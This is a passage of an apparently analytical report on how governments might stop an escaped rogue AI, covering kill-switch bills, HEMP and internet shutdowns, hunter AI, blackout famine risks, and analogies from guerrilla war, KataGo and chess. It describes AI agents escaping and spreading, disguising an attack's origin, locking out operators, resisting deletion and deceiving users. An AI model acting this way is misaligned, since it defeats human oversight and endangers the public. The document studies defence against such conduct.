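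The players' response depended almost entirely on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely on computer security.

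A wrong guess could be disastrous. If officials blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, they might start a war with the country whose help they most needed. If they blamed a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, they might share sensitive information about their networks with the attacker. An AI system that understood this would have a reason to make its attack look like a state's, although the RAND scenario did not include this.

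The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They would be useful in the first days, while investigators were still looking for the source.

In all four runs, the players doubted that the United States could shut down the machines at risk on a wide scale, and they wanted to know which systems they could shut down selectively. They had no detailed list of the infrastructure that most needed to be disconnected. The government would also need help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them foreign. Since the attacker might control a machine's software, some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the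 machines.

By the second round, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate any response.

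The exercise is better evidence of how officials might reason than of what would work. RAND wrote the scenario, including how far the agents had spread, so the players' pessimism partly reflects its assumptions. The conflict between the responses to China and to a rogue AI seems more robust, since it does not depend on the technical details. It is also easy to imagine in practice, because identifying who is responsible can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, even though it was unusually well placed to find out.

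### Kill-switch laws

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the summer's events by trying to ensure that developers can shut down their own models and that somebody can order them to do so. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. The companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

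The bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If an operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Revenue of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day, so a company just above the threshold could lose far more by defying an order than it would earn by keeping the system running. The penalty threatens only the company, so it would help if the developer was unwilling to shut the system down, but not if it was unable to.

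Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill-switch bill on 16 September, although senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to move (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On the same day, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act (ITPro, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the US standards agency develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.

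None of these proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Some lawmakers want the eventual law to include a kill switch, but there was still no clear consensus on what the law should contain.

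California has moved further towards its own rule but has not yet adopted one. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff for advanced models and recommend changes to state law by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the order does not require companies to install a switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

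The British government has been more reluctant to legislate. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on the most advanced models, although a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The June order was not Britain's, but it cut British users off from Anthropic's models without warning, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*.

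### Would a legal kill switch work?

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. This gap is serious because developers often test new models for dangerous abilities before anyone else can use them. The 15-day reporting period would also have been too long for the July attack, since OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began.

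The bill might not cover the Brown scenario either, because a mid-sized firm would be unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its agent. If the law covered the original developer, it might push the developer to keep control of the models it licenses, depending on how officials wrote the rules. Colgan and colleagues object more generally that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

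Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has a similar complaint about the June order. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, he argues that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A clear legal standard would make it harder for officials to shut down a company for political reasons, and would spare them an argument about their powers during an emergency.

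Businesses that rely on a model worry about losing it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm if officials used it too readily. The more hospitals and banks depend on a model, the more reluctant people will be to switch it off, and a hostile system could exploit that reluctance by making itself useful. Backup systems would make a shutdown less harmful and therefore easier to order.

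Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, said it would be hard to find every copy because AI also runs on phones and laptops. Companies may struggle to shut down even the agents they know about. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. All three companies may benefit from concern about AI security, but Wilson's point applies to any kill-switch law, because such a law can only make a developer stop the copies it controls.

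The switch itself could also be dangerous, as the *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. A foreign government or a rogue AI might get hold of the switch and use it to disable AI systems that hospitals, power companies or network defenders need. The article also imagines an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks its operators out, which would make a switch that works through those servers useless. A switch that staff must operate by hand inside the building would be safer against both dangers, but it would be slower, and somebody would have to be there and be willing to use it.

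## What would the most destructive countermeasures achieve, and at what cost?

If a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened people on a huge scale, switching off one data centre would not be enough. Governments might consider disabling the electricity and communications that they and the AI both depend on. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examines doing this with nuclear explosions high above the ground, which damage electronics, or by shutting down the global internet. He also considers a less destructive alternative, sending other AI programs against the rogue one.

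Vermeer considers only measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, so he leaves out local power cuts. He doubts that any of the three would work reliably. He assumes an adversary close to the worst case, which can act in the physical world as well as in computer networks and can keep running without human maintainers.

### High-altitude nuclear explosions

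When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its radiation interacts with the atmosphere and produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can damage electronics over a wide area without immediately hurting anyone below. One part of the pulse, called E1, is very fast and intense, and causes high voltages in wires and circuits. A slower part, called E3, can damage power lines and transformers. Vermeer considers a strategy that relies on E1 to destroy the AI's computers, and treats the damage from E3 mainly as a harm to people.

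The usual benchmark for the strongest E1 field on the ground is 50,000 volts per metre. That field would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment on long cables is more vulnerable. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly increases the peak field.

A building's walls, especially metal ones, block part of the pulse's field. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength, so the pulse would induce only 50 volts in the same antenna. Concrete and masonry block less, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against power surges or static electricity. Vermeer thinks that large data centres, the buildings people would most want to hit, may be especially well shielded because of their materials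 and design.

Nobody can therefore say how much of the AI's hardware a HEMP attack would disable, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. He thinks an attack could make sense only if four assumptions hold: the pulses would do enough damage, the United States has enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them, the attack would harm the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it harmed humanity's efforts to survive, and other nuclear powers would refrain from a massive counterattack.

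The number of weapons needed depends on how strong the field has to be. A weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field on the ground. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than 75 percent of the peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land (about 15 million square kilometres) would take about 150.

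The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Vermeer does not know how long this takes. An AI that noticed the first few explosions might use the interval to switch off and unplug some of its hardware.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) give a much lower number, writing in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that a single explosion could affect the entire contiguous United States. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a weapon that explodes higher up reaches a larger area with a weaker field. A weak field might disrupt a power grid, because of its long lines, but not destroy a computer inside a metal building. One or two weapons might therefore black out a country even if destroying its data centres would take dozens.

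Sources also disagree about protection. Vermeer cites experiments by an electricity research institute in which building walls and surge protectors reduced the damage even from strong fields. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) gives a more pessimistic assessment of the grid, where many components sit in metal boxes that are typically too weak to withstand such a pulse. It also predicts more damage to radio and wireless equipment than to wired networks. That would harm emergency services, which rely heavily on radio, more than data centres, which mostly communicate by cable.

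Retaliation may be the greatest danger. To reach an AI with copies in many countries, the United States would have to explode nuclear weapons above those countries, which would cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer points out that, without prior communication and a credible signal of intent, this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and that even partner nations might respond in kind. A warning would help only if the other governments believed it, and they might not, because a state planning a first strike could give the same warning.

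Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly for a worldwide attack. A smaller attack on known data centres would need fewer weapons, but people who know where the data centres are can probably cut the power instead.

### Shutting down the internet

A rogue AI might use the internet to copy itself onto more machines and coordinate its existing copies. A global internet shutdown would aim to stop both, but engineers designed the internet so that traffic can usually take another path when one fails. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Satellites also carry traffic, and large companies have built private links that bypass the public exchanges.

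No government controls all these paths. Most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States, and disconnecting the physical exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible to carry out quickly enough to be useful. People could also disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, but a capable AI could probably manage without it, because the directory exists mainly for human convenience.

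A partial shutdown might still be useful, because copying an AI system takes far more data than sending it a message. Suppose the system's weights fill one terabyte. A new copy would take a little over two hours to arrive over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the shutdown left only ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, but a short text message would still arrive in a fraction of a second. A partial shutdown could therefore slow the AI's spread considerably while doing much less to stop existing copies from working together.

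Even a perfect internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. A copy on a server in Frankfurt would keep running after losing contact with a copy in Ohio, and it could keep using any machinery it controlled on the same site. People would have to find and delete each copy separately, and organise the search without the internet. Any copy they missed could start spreading again as soon as they reconnected.

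The shutdown would interrupt services such as banking, traffic control, public safety, military communications and the control systems of power and water companies. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being unless people prepare for it. If hospitals and power companies had practised working offline, people could also keep the networks closed for longer and have more time to search.

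### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option would use narrow AI systems with little or no autonomy. He considers two designs. The first, which he calls digital vermin and credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is a self-copying program that would spread between computers and use up their processing capacity on useless calculations. The aim is to leave the rogue AI too little computing power to do much, which would not require finding or understanding it.

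Digital vermin would have to break into machines, stay there, and modify themselves faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would also have an off switch so that people could recover their computers afterwards. But the rogue AI might find and use the switch, so Vermeer thinks people might choose to leave it out. They would then have no easy way to stop a program designed to resist removal, which would be using up computers that hospitals and utilities needed. The Morris worm, a program of this general kind that spread through the early internet in 1988, did far more damage than its author expected.

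The other design, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it, which an internet shutdown cannot do. If it worked, it would also do much less damage to everyone else. It would have to be good enough at hacking to defeat an opponent that adapts, while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that must wait for human approval, or that other software restrains, may lose to an AI without such limits, but a hunter without them could itself go rogue.

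The attack on Hugging Face showed that the hacking ability exists. But a government that released hunter programs across the world's computers would have to track them much better than OpenAI tracked its own agents.

People would have one significant advantage in computing power, because they could give the hunter whole data centres, while a rogue AI on stolen machines would have to gather its computing power piece by piece and defend it. If winning depends mainly on computing power, this might make up for the limits people placed on the hunter. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative.

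He also suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit the AI's spread, and using HEMP only if everything else fails. The order matters because later steps can disable the earlier ones. Hunter programs need the internet to reach infected machines, so a shutdown would cut them off, and a HEMP attack might destroy the power supply of the data centres they run in.

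### How people would live without electricity

According to a 2008 NASA-funded study quoted in *"Selfish" algorithm for optimizing the network survivability analysis* (2012), a large blackout would cause problems with water distribution within several hours and the loss of perishable food and medicines within 12 to 24 hours. Heating, sewage disposal, telephones and fuel deliveries would also fail.

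These failures need not cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that backup infrastructure, emergency institutions, alternative suppliers and technical expertise can all keep a disruption from spreading. A HEMP attack would be unusually dangerous because it could weaken many of these protections at once. Help from abroad might not come either. *Space Weather Effects on Critical Infrastructure* (2023) says extreme solar storms would affect so many countries that they could not rescue one another as they do after an earthquake.

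Estimates differ on how many people would suffer a long blackout. Most of the evidence concerns solar storms, which can overload transformers much as the slow E3 part of a nuclear pulse does. The insurance market Lloyd's warned in a report that large parts of the United States could be without power for one to two years after an extreme storm. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024) reached a much lower estimate in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*. They modelled a once-in-10,000-year storm and found that about 1 percent of people in Europe and North America would lose power for months or years. That is still more than ten million people, and the result assumes that every region has 33 percent spare transformer capacity.

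We can't predict the effects of a HEMP attack from either estimate, because a solar storm has no equivalent of the fast E1 pulse that damages control electronics. Repairs could be slow. Moersdorf and colleagues report that large transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce, and the factories that make them also need electricity.

The gravest long-term danger is hunger. Much of the research on it comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model linking the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, checked against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack badly damaged the US grid and engineers restored it within weeks or months, people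 would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared the food fairly. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack on most of the contiguous United States could cause famine if recovery took a year.

Longer outages would also reduce harvests, because modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and powered irrigation. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of industry would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. In the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent below normal, and up to 75 percent below in some regions. Most African countries would lose less because their farms use less machinery and fertiliser. The model leaves out the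 loss of improved crop varieties for lack of data, so the real declines could be larger.

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, are more optimistic, even though they assume that yields would fall by about 60 percent. They calculate that the world could still produce 115 percent of the food people need, mainly because people would waste less and stop feeding edible crops to animals. But the food would be unevenly distributed, with about 5,500 kilocalories produced per person per day in North America and only 1,300 in Europe. One solution in the paper is to move 440 million people from Europe and Africa to North America and Oceania in wind-powered ships. Fishing and other food sources might make this unnecessary.

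The optimistic result therefore depends less on farming than on whether people could organise themselves. Cole and colleagues deliberately leave out economics and politics. They estimate that stored food would last about four months on average, but less than two in Africa, so people would have to do much of the reorganising quickly and without telephones. The related paper *Non-Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* finds that nearly everyone could also have water, heating and transport in the short and medium term. These findings show only what is physically possible, and actual deaths could be far higher.

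Denkenberger is a co-author of the storm study and all three food studies, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent teams. More importantly, the food studies cover only recovery after the damage is done. They leave out a hostile AI that keeps attacking ships, food stores or repair crews, and nuclear retaliation, which could set cities on fire and fill the upper atmosphere with smoke. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* suggests that people could survive even ten years without either normal sunlight or industry by eating foods that need little of them, but doing so would demand still more organisation from people who had just fought a nuclear war.

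### When would the damage be worth it?

Vermeer writes that a measure damaging both sides makes sense only if it reduces the AI's ability to threaten people by more than it reduces people's ability to keep resisting. He applies this test to HEMP, but it is also reasonable for an internet shutdown or any other self-damaging measure.

In a simple model, a HEMP attack improves people's odds only if it destroys a larger proportion of the AI's strength than of their own. Suppose people have 40 units of strength and the AI has 60, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so people have a 40 percent chance. If the attack destroys half of people's strength and 80 percent of the AI's, people have 20 units left against 12, and their chance rises to about 63 percent. If shielding limits the AI's losses to 20 percent, people have 20 units against 48, and their chance falls to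 about 29 percent. If both sides lose the same proportion, people's chance stays at 40 percent despite the harm they have suffered.

The speed of recovery matters as much as the initial losses. A hostile AI might have a few well-shielded data centres with their own power supply, robots that can maintain them, and backup copies on disconnected disks. After a HEMP attack, it could replace its lost copies as soon as it had working machines to run them on. People might wait a year or more for transformers while they tried to find food and water. Against such an AI, the attack would fail the test badly, because it would remove the computers, communications and electricity that people needed to fight back.

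An internet shutdown might work better against the same AI, because backups and shielding do not help its separate sites communicate. It would still fail if the AI had its own links between sites, or if each site could continue the conflict alone.

The result is different if the AI runs on the public grid. Without electricity, it stops completely once its batteries and generators run out, whereas people can live for weeks or months without power, though they would suffer terribly. A long blackout could therefore pass the test. But such an AI also depends on human labour. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that about 378,000 people work in US electricity supply, not counting the construction and manufacturing workers who help maintain it, and expects that most of the system would stop working if society collapsed.

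If those workers are willing to help and still control their equipment, they can turn the power off without a nuclear weapon, and turn it back on when people need it. HEMP would have an advantage only if people had lost control of the grid, or if the AI were running in countries whose governments refused to act. The danger of nuclear retaliation would be greatest in the second case. Advance agreements would be a much safer way to get those governments' help, and Vermeer argues that such planning could allow coordinated local and national responses instead of a single global attack.

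The adversary in Vermeer's own scenario does not need human maintainers, so it is more like the AI with shielded data centres. People would be most tempted to use HEMP against such a system, but it would also be the most likely to recover.

A blackout that worked would also have to end. The AI's weights would still be on the disks of machines that had lost power, and some of them might start running it again when the electricity came back. People would have to restore power one area at a time and check the computers in each before reconnecting them, which would prolong the blackout for everyone still waiting.

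## When have weaker or less skilled opponents beaten stronger ones?

If an AI system could rebuild after a nuclear pulse faster than people could, it would be the stronger side in the conflict. But weaker sides sometimes win. Guerrilla armies have worn down great powers, and human players have beaten computer programs that were far better than they were.

The cases below involve different kinds of weakness. A guerrilla army has fewer soldiers and weapons than its enemy, but its commanders are just as intelligent. A chess player who starts a queen ahead of a computer has more resources but much less skill. People fighting a newly escaped AI system would be more like the chess player, because they would still control nearly all the world's computers, power stations and weapons. Against a self-sufficient superintelligence, they might have both less skill and fewer usable resources, and no winner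 in these cases faced both disadvantages.

### Wars between unequal sides

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and counted a war as asymmetric if half the stronger side's power was at least five times the weaker side's. He halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere.

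Arreguín-Toft explains these upsets by how the two sides' strategies combine. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy targets its will to fight. For the weaker side, an indirect strategy means guerrilla warfare, in which it avoids open battle and wears the enemy down until it gives up. For the stronger side, it means what he calls barbarism, chiefly attacks on civilians. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the difference in power and the stronger side should win quickly, but if their approaches differ, the war drags on and the stronger side may abandon it.

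The results fit this theory. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches were the same and 4.9 years when they differed.

In Vietnam, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam by this measure. American forces repeatedly destroyed regular North Vietnamese units, so the North put more resources into the guerrilla war in the South. There, the Americans relied heavily on air strikes and artillery, which killed many civilians, and the balance slowly shifted towards the guerrillas.

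The 63 percent figure is based on only about 22 of the 170 wars, judging by the share of wars with differing approaches that Arreguín-Toft gives for each fifty-year period. The weaker side would have won about 14 of those 22 wars and about 36 of the other 148, so most of its victories came in wars where both sides used the same approach.

With so few cases, the classification of each war matters. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. He also gives each war a single label, even if the strategies changed during the war. He labels the South African War of 1899–1902 by its last phase, and Vietnam by averaging four overlapping contests. Reclassifying three of the weaker side's 14 wins as losses would lower its success rate to 50 percent. The list of wars may also be incomplete. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, an appendix to a later study, adds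 18 colonial wars to those in three existing data sets, including Arreguín-Toft's.

Souva (2007), in his review *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that armies do not choose their strategies at random. Geography, technology and the type of government all influence the choice, and may also influence who wins. Mountains, for example, make guerrilla warfare possible and a country hard to occupy. Souva adds that the published totals do not show how often guerrilla warfare failed. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that in civil wars, governments tend to win irregular conflicts and rebels do better in conventional ones, the opposite of what people usually assume about guerrillas.

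The theory also explains little of the change over time. According to Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, the stronger side's share of victories fell from 88 percent in 1800–1849 to 49 percent in 1950–1999. He credits the spread of guerrilla warfare after the Second World War. But wars in which the two sides used differing approaches rose only from 6 to 22 percent of the total. At the win rates above, this would have raised the weaker side's share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 39. For wars against insurgents, Lyall and Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), instead attribute the change to mechanised armies collecting less information from local people. An AI might not have this problem, because it could learn about people from their phones, cameras and messages.

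### Could people fight an AI as guerrillas?

Guerrillas need a sanctuary, such as a forest or a friendly country across the border, and a population that gives them food, information and recruits. In the Caucasus, mountain fighters escaped into the beech forests, and Russian armies could make no progress against them until the Russians cut the forests down. Guerrillas also depend on the enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families within its reach. In 1900, after the British had captured one of their capitals, the Boer commanders in South Africa narrowly decided to keep fighting, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps.

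An AI system might have less reason for restraint than the British or the Russians did. If it had no use for people or farmland, it could destroy both. It would also have no voters to tire of the war. Arreguín-Toft discusses Andrew Mack's older theory that great powers lose small wars because they have less at stake than their opponents, so their publics or rival elites eventually force them to stop. An AI that expected people to delete it if it lost would have its survival at stake.

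The stronger side's chance of winning also depends on what it wants. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of political scientist Patricia L. Sullivan's research, 75 percent of major powers' military interventions succeed when brute force can achieve their aims. When the aims depend on the target country's compliance, fewer than half succeed, and the interventions last more than twice as long. An AI that still depended on human labour would need people to comply, while a self-sufficient AI that only wanted people out of the way could use brute force.

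People who resist a self-sufficient system could still win a better settlement by increasing its losses, but only if it would rather settle than keep fighting.

A hostile AI system could also be the weaker side. If it had copied itself across thousands of machines, it would resemble a guerrilla force. It could hide on computers that people depend on too much to switch off, get help from users who found it useful or had been deceived by it, and avoid open confrontation until it was stronger. People would be in the position of the great power, with far more resources but a public that might tire of internet shutdowns and power cuts. If long wars favour the weaker side, people would have good reason to act quickly against such a system.

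### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by surrounding it completely. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo tends to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. It can make this mistake even when it searches up to ten million positions before each move.

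The adversary program, rather than a human player, found this weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly, using access to KataGo's network to predict its replies. KataGo did not learn from those games, so a trick that worked once kept working. A member of the research team, an amateur player, then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs, although the attack had been found by searching for weaknesses in KataGo alone.

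KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo could still be beaten. The researchers trained an earlier adversary further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 percent of games. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this adversary and another one to KataGo's training. The researchers then produced a new adversary that used a larger ring and won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

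The defence helped somewhat, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program. But KataGo still lost more than half its games to an attack that its developer had trained it to resist. These results are more than two years old, so they do not show whether the current version has the same weakness.

The KataGo attack is the best evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. People might find such weaknesses in a hostile AI if they had a copy of it, enough computing power, and time to search. The developer of an escaped system would often have the copy and the computing power, and could look for inputs that make the system stop working, reveal its other copies, or misjudge a situation.

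Attacking an escaped AI this way would be much harder than attacking KataGo. The adversary could play as many games of Go as it needed, and each ended with a clear result. Wars can't be repeated for practice like that, so researchers would have to test small parts of a conflict in simulation and hope that the results carried over to the real system. The escaped AI could also search its own copies for weaknesses and repair them, which KataGo could not do.

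### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* how US Marines outwitted an AI sensor. The technology came from Squad X, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Business Insider reports that the DARPA team had spent six days training the system with Marines' help. Eight Marines then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

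The sensor missed all of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another covered himself with branches and walked like a fir tree.

This is an anecdote rather than an experiment. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, Scharre quotes the story from a source called Phil. The published accounts don't include the number of attempts or which tricks failed.

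This seems to have worked because the system was meant to detect people walking, and somersaulting Marines did not look like people walking. The Marines had also helped to train it, so they had a good idea of what its training had covered. If the engineers had added somersaults and boxes to that training, those particular tricks would probably have stopped working.

Such odd behaviour would be much less useful against a capable modern system. A box crossing a traffic circle by itself is suspicious even to someone who has never seen a person hide in one, and an AI that can reason about what it sees could notice this without special training. It might also check a second camera or the Marines' phones. The story is therefore good evidence about simple detectors, which a hostile AI might still use in large numbers because they are cheap, but poor evidence about an AI interpreting their reports.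 It also doesn't show whether unpredictable choices help against a good reasoner, because the Marines' success did not depend on choosing at random.

### How many pieces is skill worth?

Chess can show how far extra resources make up for less skill, because a strong player facing a weak one can start without some pieces, a handicap known as "odds". In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal used odds to test how large an advantage an ordinary player needs against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs.

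Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the weaker player's rating is lower by d, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A gap of 400 rating points gives the weaker player about one point in eleven games. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, a gap of 2449, so titotal could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million from an equal start.

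Against the chess engine Stockfish without its queen, titotal won about 90 percent of games. They were about even when Stockfish played without its two bishops, although titotal describes only four such games. When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one, and when it was missing only a knight, titotal had no hope of winning.

titotal's method at queen odds was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal started with 39 points against 30. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 against 18. The difference is still nine points, but titotal's advantage has grown from 30 percent to 50 percent, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

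The rook result shows that the kind of resource matters as well as the amount. A rook is worth almost as much as two bishops, but it starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. Many of the resources people would have against a rogue AI are also slow to bring into use. An army that needs two weeks to mobilise, or a law that requires a court hearing before anyone can cut the power, would not help in the first days of a conflict.

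A resource is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong player but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Governments that had never practised a shutdown might likewise gain little from controlling the electricity grid.

### Programs that learn to play with fewer pieces

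Stockfish was a poor test of what a more skilled opponent can do with fewer resources. It chooses the moves that work best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so its method does little to favour positions where a human is likely to make a mistake. Readers raised this objection when the post appeared as *When do brains beat brawn in chess* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

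Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play at a handicap. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela play as if its opponent were weaker. They then trained separate networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. The networks are highly specialised. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the odds network learned from games in which White was the stronger player, so it needs a special version of the program to play Black.

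The adapted Leela is much stronger than Stockfish when playing without a queen. In March 2025 Kaufman, who helps to run these programs, estimated the rating a human would need on the chess site Lichess to break even against Leela in games of about five minutes a side. It was 2550 when Leela started without a queen and 3050 when it started without a rook. Only a few people in the world are rated above 3000. titotal was rated 1200 on the same scale, 1,350 points below break-even at queen odds. By the Elo formula, such a player would win about one game in 2,400 against the adapted Leela, compared with nine in ten against Stockfish. The comparison is rough, since the formula is unreliable for such large gaps and more time to think would help the human. Still, a LessWrong reviewer was right that Leela severely undermines titotal's main result.

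Even the best human players struggle against the chess engine Leela when it starts without a piece. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading fast chess players, drew a match against Leela at queen odds. He then lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game series. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so he gave the players an extra second per move. In the more than 400 games that followed, only one player finished ahead. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with one of the highest fast-chess ratings in the world, won 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

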